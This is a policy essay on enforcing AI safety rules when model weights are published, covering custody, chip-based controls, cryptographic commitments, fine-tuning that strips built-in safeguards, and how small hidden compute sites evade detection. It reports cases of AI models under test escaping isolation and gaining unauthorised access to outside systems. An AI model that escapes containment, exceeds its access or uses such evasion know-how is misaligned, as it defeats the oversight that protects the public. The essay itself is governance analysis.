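# Enforcing AI safety rules without central custody of the models

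## What custody does, and what a rule needs without it

An AI model is under central custody when one company or authority keeps the only usable copy and everyone else uses the model through a service. ChatGPT and Claude work this way. Developers of many other models publish them for anyone to download, and people then run them on their own machines, in rented data centres, or across computers belonging to many different owners. Most enforcement of AI safety rules relies on a custodian. For example, a ban on helping with cyberattacks works because the company that runs the service applies it to every request. For models without a custodian, researchers and governments have proposed other means of enforcement, including special chips, cryptography, data centre inspections, cooperation between providers, and lawsuits.

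### Weights, chips and computation

A large AI model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. To train a model, the developer starts with random weights, feeds in enormous quantities of text or images, and adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the model's predictions improve. Fine-tuning is further training of an already working model on a much smaller set of examples, for instance to make it good at contract law or to make it refuse dangerous requests. Running the model, called inference, computes answers without changing the weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, including letting a model use more computation on each answer. A rule that covers only the initial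 training run therefore covers a shrinking share of what makes a model capable.

A model's weights are a file, and whoever has a copy can run the model, fine-tune it and pass it on. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone have a copy.

Developers train and run large models on AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, which are built to do arithmetic on a huge scale. This work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, so a regulator can write a rule that applies only above a certain total, called a compute threshold. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, which required developers to report any system trained with more than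 10^26 FLOP. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP a second at its peak. If it sustains 40% of that, 100,000 H100s need 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 10^5) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach the threshold. That fleet size is realistic, since the paper puts a typical frontier developer at more than 100,000 such chips.

### What a custodian can do

A custodian can filter requests, log them, have the model refuse them, ban a customer and withdraw the model. Anthropic has used most of these powers on Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. It trained the model to decline dangerous requests and added classifiers, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as smaller AI systems that check a conversation as it happens and block whatever looks like harmful cybersecurity work. The company deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless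 so that they would miss fewer harmful ones, and many users complained. It also keeps customers' data for 30 days so that its staff can investigate attempts to get round the safeguards.

Filters, trained-in refusals, logging and account bans all depend on the developer holding the only copy of the model's weights. A filter is a separate program that sits in front of the weights, so anyone who has the weights can leave it out. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call disabling it trivial. Refusals are trained into the weights, but anyone with a copy can fine-tune them away, and the same paper reports that people have already produced thousands of open-weight text models with the safeguards disabled. Logging ends because, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), no centralised point remains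 from which the developer could observe use. The developer can still monitor altered versions that people host in public, or look at abuse of comparable models on its own service and guess that something similar is happening with the downloaded ones, but it can't cut off a user by closing an account.

The clearest loss without custody is the ability to withdraw a model, which Casper and colleagues illustrate with two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran as a service. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively sycophantic and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. If OpenAI stopped offering that model, it would be harder to find, but every existing copy would still work.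 *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that this makes what a developer does before an open release more important.

### The case for custody, and the case against

One episode supports arguments both for and against central custody. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the country, from Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the product as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Access returned on 1 July with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's figures, blocks the technique behind the government's concern in more than 99% of cases.

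Few arrangements make rules easier to enforce than central custody. The order had to be enforced in only one place, and it took effect at once for users, who had no say and no way around it. The repair also reached them all this way. No government could have done the same with a model that people had already downloaded.

The reasons for the order are hard to judge because the letter gave no specifics. Anthropic, which was hardly a neutral judge, found in its own tests that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in the report that alarmed officials. No one, including Anthropic's customers, had a chance to contest the order before it took effect. The European Commission, which had only recently gained access to the models, was left assessing what a foreign directive meant for its own citizens, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after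 Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Anthropic still faces the risk of another shutdown, as Bove (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The company's objection was narrow, since it wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is transparent and grounded in technical facts. Such a process would make the power fairer, but the government could still affect every user in the world through one company.

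Central custody also creates a single point of failure. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) describes a report that an unauthorised group had got into an earlier, restricted Mythos model through a supplier's systems. Anthropic was investigating the report in April 2026. Using a model through somebody else's access is less serious than copying its weights. But a thief with the weights would have everything that someone who downloads an open model has, while the public would have none of the benefits that Casper and colleagues credit to openness, such as independent safety research and a wider spread of power.

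Custody does not guarantee safety. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI models under test escaped their isolation and compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models under test had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies were running the models with fewer safeguards than their customers get, in order to measure what the models could do. A custodian's filters apply to its public service, and the custodian decides when to switch them off for its own use. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that Meta disclosed similar behaviour in its own testing. The European Commission could open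 formal probes of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December 2026, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, took the breach as proof that safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret", in a statement carried by Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). His company depends on open models, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but the incidents do support the weaker claim that somebody outside the company needs to be able to check.

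### When the alternatives act

Several of the alternatives work through chips because, as O'Gara and colleagues explain, data and algorithms can be copied and sent around the world, while a chip is a physical object that its owner can keep from others. Few companies make advanced chips, and high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule about them need not affect phones or cars. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists 20 such mechanisms and groups them by whether they monitor, verify or enforce. Someone deciding whether to break a rule would find it more useful to ask when each mechanism acts.

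Some enforcement mechanisms act before a computation takes place. The clearest example is an offline licence. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a chip that needs a valid licence to run, uses up the licence as it works, and slows down or stops when the licence runs out. This prevents violations without needing a court, but a mistaken refusal also stops legitimate work.

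Other mechanisms act while the computation runs or after it has finished. A chip can issue an attestation, which is a signed statement of what software it is running, and a developer can supply a mathematical proof of what it computed. Inspectors can measure a data centre from outside, and providers can compare signs of misuse. These mechanisms produce evidence but stop nothing by themselves, and evidence deters only if some authority is able and willing to act on it. Liability applies later, after someone has suffered harm. It deters through the fear of paying damages, so it needs a defendant whom the victim can find and who can pay.

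### Signatures and commitments

Nearly all the technical proposals use two pieces of cryptography. The first is the digital signature, which relies on a pair of linked keys, both very large numbers. The owner keeps one secret and publishes the other. The owner uses the secret key to compute a code for each message that nobody else could feasibly produce, and anyone can use the public key to check the code against the message. If a single character of the message changes, the check fails. A licensing authority can sign a licence this way, and a chip that contains the matching public key will reject a forgery even offline. The check doesn't show whether the signed statement is true or whether someone else has obtained the secret key.

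A commitment is a short fingerprint that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. The developer computes it by running the data m and a random number r through a public function H, which gives c = H(m, r). The random number prevents outsiders from testing guesses about m. Suppose a developer gives an inspector c for its model's weights in January. In June the inspector asks to see the weights and r, perhaps inside a secure room, and recomputes the fingerprint. If it matches c, these are the weights the developer committed to in January, because no computer can feasibly find a different file with the same fingerprint. The developer could still have committed to the wrong model in January, and detecting that requires something other than cryptography.

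### Will it stop a determined violator?

The first test for any mechanism is whether it would stop or deter someone who has decided to break the rule and looks for the easiest way to do so. An average detection rate doesn't measure this. Suppose that 80% of AI chips are covered hardware, meaning they carry some monitoring mechanism, and that the mechanism catches 90% of violations on those chips. If violators pick their chips at random, the average detection rate is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, but a violator who can choose will use the other 20% and never be caught.

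The effect on deterrence is just as large. Say a violation is worth 100 to the violator and the penalty is 200. With a 72% chance of being penalized, the expected penalty is 144, so the violator loses by breaking the rule. On the uncovered chips the expected penalty is zero, and it would still be zero if the penalty were raised to 2,000. Making the uncovered route more expensive does help. If those chips are so scarce or slow that using them costs the violator an extra 30, the violation is still worth 70, and the mechanism deters only when the extra cost exceeds 100. In general, a rule deters violations only if the extra cost plus the expected penalty exceeds the gain on every available route.

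Whether a 20% gap in coverage is tolerable depends on what the violator needs. In a country with a million AI chips, the gap is 200,000 chips, twice as many as the 29-day training run above used. In a country with 100,000 chips, the gap is 20,000, and the same run would take nearly five months. Someone who only wants to run a stolen model needs just a few chips, so either gap is large enough.

Under export controls on chips, exporters check buyers against an official US blacklist. But CNAS observes that a buyer can get a new corporate identity within hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it. Checking the listed names more thoroughly therefore does little to stop such a buyer.

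### Who ends up with the power?

The second test is about concentration. A mechanism that stopped every violator could still be a bad bargain if it handed one institution control over everybody's computing. Four questions measure this, and the June shutdown supplies answers for custody:

- Who can change the rule? Anthropic could retune its classifiers whenever it liked, and the US government could override the company by letter.
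- Who sees the data? Anthropic, for 30 days.
- Who can switch the machines off? Anthropic could cut off the service, and so, through Anthropic, could the government.
- How many must agree? One government had to give the order and one company had to comply. No second institution had to approve.

Hardware mechanisms raise these questions too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that officials or firms could use chip controls to surveil legitimate research, suppress competitors, or deny computing for political reasons, and that a system belonging to one vendor or one country would recreate the imbalance of power it was supposed to correct. It proposes open standards that work across vendors. CNAS contrasts two older devices. The Clipper chip, a project of the US National Security Agency, had a built-in back door through which officials could reach private data. Apple's Secure Enclave, in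 iPhones and MacBooks, protects the customer's data and admits only legitimate system software. CNAS treats the Secure Enclave as the model to follow. It plainly is for controlling who sees the data, but it looks less good for controlling who can change the rule, since Apple alone decides which software counts as legitimate.

Designers can most easily change the answer to the last of the four questions, for instance by dividing a signing key among several institutions so that none can act alone. But this slows action. The June directive took effect the same day because only one company had to comply. A system that needed signatures from five of seven institutions would have taken longer to use, whether for abuse or in a real emergency.

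## A downloaded model on an ordinary machine

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no company or government can change the rules for all its users at once. Enforcement then depends on the safeguards the developer trained into the weights, rules about the machines that run them, and the defences of anyone a user might attack.

### From release to private use

Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shows how possible enforcers lose their power over a model when its weights are published. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026, according to the investor Tunguz, and planned to publish the weights at the end of the month. Until then Moonshot had all a custodian's powers and could still decide against publication, and the Chinese government could give it orders. Other governments could do little more than test the model and publish the results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI)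 and its American counterpart CAISI published theirs on 23 July in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

A site that hosts published models, such as Hugging Face, can refuse a model or take it down, but this doesn't affect existing copies. If a user rents a machine to run the model, the cloud company knows who is paying and can close the account, though it doesn't normally see what the user asks the model. If the user owns the machine, no outsider is involved in running the model.

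The distribution of power here is the reverse of that in the June shutdown. Everyone who holds a copy sets its rules, sees the data and controls the off switch, without needing anyone else's agreement. There is no central power to abuse, but nothing in the arrangement stops a determined violator. The only recourse is a later court case against the user, or perhaps against someone who modified the model.

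### How much machine a model needs

The number of people who can run a model privately depends mostly on memory, because a machine has to hold the model's weights in memory to run it at a useful speed. Developers usually train with 16 bits for each number in the weights, called a parameter, but people who run models at home often round the parameters to 4 bits, which makes the model slightly less accurate. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, a model with 30 billion parameters needs 15 GB, which fits on a good gaming graphics card with 24 or 32 GB. At 16 bits the same model would need 60 GB and wouldn't fit. A model with a trillion parameters needs 500 GB even at 4 bits, which takes a server with eight 80 GB AI chips.

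The table shows this calculation for four open-weight models. Tunguz gives the sizes of Kimi K3 and Inkling, a model from the American company Thinking Machines. Gemma 4 31B, from Google DeepMind, is in the data from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. The figures exclude the extra memory a model uses while running.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware that can hold it |
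|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 15.5 GB | One gaming graphics card |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 120 billion | About 60 GB | One 80 GB AI chip |
| Inkling | 975 billion | About 490 GB | One server with eight 80 GB chips |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Three such servers |

A rule that works through data-centre chips can therefore cover Kimi K3 and Inkling but not Gemma. gpt-oss-120b is a borderline case because a few gaming cards together can also hold it. Users can also run larger models from ordinary computer memory, but much more slowly. Even Kimi K3 needs only 24 chips, and finding an installation that small is a separate problem.

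Thresholds based on training computation miss many of these models too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that the EU's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 4.9 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120b and 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, so both fall below the threshold. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, against 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5, whose training took about eleven times as much computation by Epoch AI's speculative estimate. The European Commission can designate a model on other grounds, but a developer whose model is just under the threshold has no automatic duty to treat it as dangerous. Fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards takes so little computation that it would fall below any threshold of this kind.

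### How long built-in safeguards last

*The Open-Weight Paradox* recounts an experiment by Qi and colleagues (2024) on Meta's open-weight Llama-2 and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its service. As few as ten training examples compromised the safeguards, at a cost of less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service. OpenAI's custody of its model didn't prevent this, although OpenAI, unlike Meta, could afterwards inspect customers' training examples or stop offering fine-tuning. According to the same paper, AISI reported in 2025 that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough to compromise the safeguards of newer models, and that the available techniques against tampering were inadequate.

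By 2026, testers often found few safeguards to remove. The tests that summer for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* ran largely unimpeded, with only occasional refusals from DeepSeek V4-Pro. The safety organisation SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (research that could serve either medicine or weapons). The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

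Some researchers have tried to make model weights resistant to tampering. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) simulated fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusted the weights so that those attacks failed. In their tests, the safeguards held through hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning, each step being one round of adjustments to the weights. But in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that small changes to the test could make such defences fail. This weakness is serious because someone with a private copy can make as many attempts as they like without anyone seeing the failures.

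Filtering the training data has worked better. A model that never learned something has no hidden knowledge for fine-tuning to uncover, so an attacker has to teach it from scratch. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had removed documents that could help with biological weapons. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models given safeguards after training, and filtering did not lower their performance on unrelated subjects.

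This is a real improvement, but the attacks take little computation. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the longest of these attacks used 6 × 6.9 × 10^9 × 3 × 10^8 = 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP. One H100 running at 40% of its peak could do that in about nine hours. The main protection is the difficulty of finding the right texts, which takes expertise that an amateur lacks and a state weapons programme has. The paper also reports that the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool.

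Hacking is probably harder to filter out than weapons biology, because finding a flaw in a program and fixing it take much the same knowledge. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and announced that it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* also advertises "major advances in coding". Improving coding and reducing hacking ability probably conflict somewhere. Since the company plans to publish the weights, the reduction will protect against determined attackers only if restoring the ability by further training is expensive.

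All these methods let the developer restrict the model only once, before release. The developer decides what information the model will lack and which tasks it won't perform, for legitimate researchers as well as criminals. After release, the developer can't tighten or abuse the restrictions.

### How far behind open models are

If safeguards can't be relied on, it matters how soon open-weight models match today's best closed models. AISI treats this delay as time for defenders to prepare, since they can use the closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same ability without restrictions.

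Open-weight models are only a few months behind closed models in general ability. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for January to May 2026, or 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On hacking, AISI found in July that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks, and one from a little under seven months earlier on simulated attacks against whole networks. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) gives the most recent figure, based on October tests of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

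The October figure doesn't show that the gap is widening again, because the two organisations used different tests. A lag in months is also an awkward measure when closed models improve in jumps, because an open model a few months behind can then be far less capable, as Kimi K3's score against the top US models suggests. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were among the largest advances in hacking that AISI had recorded. AISI warns that its July result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the April jump.

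Models that fit on a gaming card are further behind the frontier. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best of them in August 2025 matched the frontier from a year or less earlier. The original analysis, which Longterm Wiki preserves, gives a lag of 6 to 12 months for an RTX 5090, a card that then cost under $2,500. It adds that the practical lag may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks. This measurement is more than a year old and covers general ability. If the same lag applied to hacking, a model with the hacking abilities of the April 2026 frontier would run on a gaming card by about April 2027, and no rule on data-centre chips would affect it.

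### Attackers with cheap open models

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. The attackers use software originally built for testing a client's defences, in which an AI agent works through an attack by itself. The agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to the wide availability of this software, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers sell unauthorised access to models hosted by others, so custody of the weights doesn't prevent attackers from getting access.

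Such models are cheap to use, according to AISI's figures. At advertised prices, one long simulated attack on a network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could try it on about seventy targets for the price of one attempt with Opus.

The attackers gained speed, scale and persistence, but the NCSC saw no new kinds of weakness. It concluded that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks are also noisy and so easy to detect, although the agency warned that later tools may be stealthier. These findings are good evidence that ordinary defences still work, though an agency sees only the attacks that someone noticed. One of the tools was reportedly behind an October attack that compromised the European Commission, so the victims aren't all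 small or careless organisations.

### Does restricting access push use out of sight?

Vinicius Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argued in April 2026 in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open models can make enforcement harder. He notes that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those countries have regions that offer AI chips. For most other countries, downloading a trained model is the main way to get one under their own control. If governments block downloads without offering an alternative, Gomes expects people to use unapproved tools, become more dependent on foreign cloud companies, or turn to providers outside Western rules. Auditors would then lose the partial view they have of how models are used.

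His evidence shows that people evade restrictions. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the consultancy Gartner, 69% suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. But neither case concerns a restriction on open weights, and neither shows how many people obeyed. If a third of users evade a ban, it still cuts use by two thirds. Showing that restriction is counterproductive would require comparing total harm with and without it, and nobody has those figures.

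Publishing a model's weights doesn't keep its users in view of an auditor, because the auditor can't see what people run on their own machines. To address this, Gomes would combine open weights with controls built into chips, such as the sealed enclosures of the flexHEG proposal. That could work for a trillion-parameter model in a data centre, but it wouldn't work for a model on a gaming card unless the controls extended to consumer hardware, where he himself describes how easily small models run.

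Publishing a dangerous model is also harder to correct than withholding a harmless one. A developer can release a withheld model a month later, with only a delay for its users, but can't recall a published one. This favours waiting when an ability is new and nobody yet knows how much harm it could do. The case for waiting is much weaker once a comparable model is public, because a second one adds little to what attackers have. Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, already describes open models as "extremely useful in orchestrating various offensive cybersecurity tasks". Several of the strongest come from China, so restricting American developers wouldn't remove them.

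Gomes accepts that access limits can reduce real risks, especially for extreme capabilities. He claims only that displacement may cancel the gain if nothing replaces the restricted models. That seems right for everyday uses, where people who lose one tool look for another, but less convincing for the few abilities that no public model yet has.

### Defences at the target

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse should be downstream of the model, for instance in email filters and browsers, where they work no matter which model the attacker used. They say a model often lacks the context to tell a harmful request from a harmless one, since a persuasive email, for example, could be used for marketing or for fraud. Keeping capable models out of the wrong hands, they argue, would also require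 every developer and every government to cooperate indefinitely. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, reached a similar position in *My techno-optimism* (2023), where he calls for speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack.

Under this view, power stays spread out because thousands of organisations defend themselves and none controls anyone else's computer. Whether these defences would stop a determined attacker depends on the kind of attack.

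For cyberattacks, most of the evidence up to November supports it. Defenders are using the same models. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in one month. The best open models also still had clear limits in the summer. In an AISI test, GLM-5.2 stalled after about step 11 of a simulated 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network.

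But a defence at the target has to be in place before the attack. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Attackers can use a fix to find the flaw, so faster discovery helps defenders only if they also shorten the wait between publishing a repair and installing it. Large software companies may manage this, but a hospital with old equipment that it can't easily update may not, and the resilience view leaves it to bear the consequences.

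Stronger defences may not hold for long either. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a test on a simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. A custodian can refuse to do that for customers, but a developer that releases a model openly can't prevent users from doing it themselves. If open models stay six or seven months behind, one of them could do the same by about the middle of 2027. The NCSC also appears to have become more worried. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published the same day, warned that progress at the frontier "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".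 The NCSC's reassurance the week before was about that autumn's attacks, and organisations that rely on that reassurance have perhaps half a year to improve their defences.

The resilience view is weaker for biological harm. Nobody can protect human bodies as quickly as a software company can repair millions of machines, which it can do overnight. Britain gave its first COVID-19 vaccinations outside trials eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and that was exceptionally fast. Buterin's proposals include cleaner indoor air, earlier detection of outbreaks and better vaccines. These would also help against natural epidemics, so they are worth funding whatever one thinks about AI, but they take years to build, while the measured lag of open models is only months. A company can usually restore its systems after an attack, but a pathogen that spreads can kill people far from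 the first victim, so a defence that stops 99 attempts out of 100 may still be inadequate.

Besides a model, a would-be attacker needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and each of these gives somebody a chance to intervene. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check what a customer is asking for. The check works whether the customer's advice came from an open model, a closed one or a textbook, and it doesn't depend on the victim's defences.

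The two fields therefore call for different rules on release. For hacking, withholding weights mainly gives defenders time, and is worth doing if they use it. The case for filtering the training data and testing the model before release is stronger for biology, because the knowledge is easier to separate from ordinary uses and the defences at the target are slow. Even Buterin doesn't rely on defence alone. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he described a worldwide slowdown of industrial-scale AI hardware as a fallback in case liability rules prove too weak, though this would not stop a model running on a gaming card.

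## Small, hidden and scattered computing

A government can enforce rules on the users of a trillion-parameter model through the data-centre chips that run it, but only if it knows where those chips are. A site with 100,000 chips would be hard to overlook. But a few racks in an office building attract no attention, and machines in different countries can now train a model together over the internet.

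### Three ways a rule on chips can fail

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory start from the principle that if someone has enough chips to break an international agreement, those chips must be under control. They divide this task into three problems: keeping new chips from going to owners outside the system, finding existing chips that remain hidden when the system starts, and preventing monitored sites from breaking the rules. For each, they examine whether enforcement still works as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. The paper covers only AI chips, not gaming cards.

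New chips can be controlled effectively because so few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could therefore follow each chip from the factory to its data centre, and later location checks could show whether it stayed there. As a last resort, governments could stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect monitoring of known sites to work at any scale, since inspectors can check each chip separately and cut the power to a whole site if doubts remain.

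Finding hidden chips is the first task to fail, because smaller sites give off fewer signs and resemble more ordinary buildings. If control of new chips worked perfectly, inspectors would have to search only once, at the start of the agreement, and the hidden stock would slowly wear out. But better training methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability, so a hidden stock could become more dangerous even as it shrank.

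### How small a site can hide

Investigators can trace a chip's owner more easily than its location. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, which estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these (78%) to the companies that own them, but located sites holding only 15% of the total. It searched only for large facilities and used public information, so an intelligence agency could probably find more.

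Of the other 4.5 million chips, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China and nearly all the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster, and a very high one, since the largest data centres at the end of 2025 each had the capacity of about 300,000 Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

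The best outside clue to a computing site is its cooling equipment. A site with the computing capacity of 10,000 Nvidia H100s draws about 10 MW and needs rows of cooling towers or a large chiller plant, either of which looks out of place beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with the capacity of 1,000 H100s needs only air-cooled chillers, the same ones that hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use. A site with the capacity of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive outside sign, because its cooling units resemble the air conditioners on 43% of American commercial buildings.

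Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. Only an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, few enough to check one by one, but millions of ordinary commercial customers use about as much power as 100 H100s. AI computing draws a steady load day and night, but so does cryptocurrency mining, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. No published study shows how often monitoring electricity use would raise a false alarm.

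The 10 MW limit for satellites rests on a single analysis, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. Joshua Clymer's data-centre classifier recognised every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. This is good evidence that analysts can find sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, but four misses are weak evidence that they can't find smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods. Concealment, however, makes even large sites harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

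### What a thousand chips can do

Whether an invisible site matters depends on what it can train. At 40% of their peak, 1,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^17 FLOP a second. They take 10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^17) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach 10^24 FLOP, and about 290 days to reach 10^25. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes.

| H100s | Power | What shows from outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
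|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 290 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like a hospital's | 29 days | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 3 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling on a much larger scale | 7 hours | 3 days |

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set thresholds. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit those above 10^25. Miotti and colleagues, and separately Anthony Aguirre, would require a licence from 10^25 and prohibit only runs above 10^27. A site with 1,000 H100s, which satellites would probably miss, could exceed the strictest of these limits in a month but would take 79 years to reach 10^27. Sites that small are therefore a serious problem for the two stricter prohibitions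 but hardly a problem for the two set at 10^27.

Two of the proposals also limit computing speed, which stops a patient violator from building a large site and describing it as a small one. Miotti and colleagues would prohibit anything faster than 10^19 FLOP a second, which corresponds to 10,000 H100s at a peak of about 10^15 each. Aguirre's limit of 10^20 corresponds to 100,000. Detection mostly works at both sizes if nobody is hiding the site.

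Training a model with 10^24 FLOP now takes little equipment. One example is Marin, a project at the open research lab Open Athena with ten full-time staff. According to Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, it planned to train its largest model on 18 trillion tokens in about three months. The model has 535 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them for each token. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, the run would take 6 × 23 × 10^9 × 18 × 10^12 ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, lists the hardware as 11 racks of Nvidia's GB200 system, which hold 792 AI chips. Each rack draws roughly 120 kW, so the installation would need about 1.3 MW before cooling.

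*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that Marin started in mid-August and finished this stage on 5 November, so its average speed over those eleven weeks was close to that of the 1,000 H100s in the example. The proposal by Scher and colleagues would have made the run illegal. Marin did not try to hide the run and published its progress as it went. It also rented the chips from the cloud company CoreWeave, which knew who its customer was. A violator would have to do without such a supplier, which is a bigger obstacle than the building.

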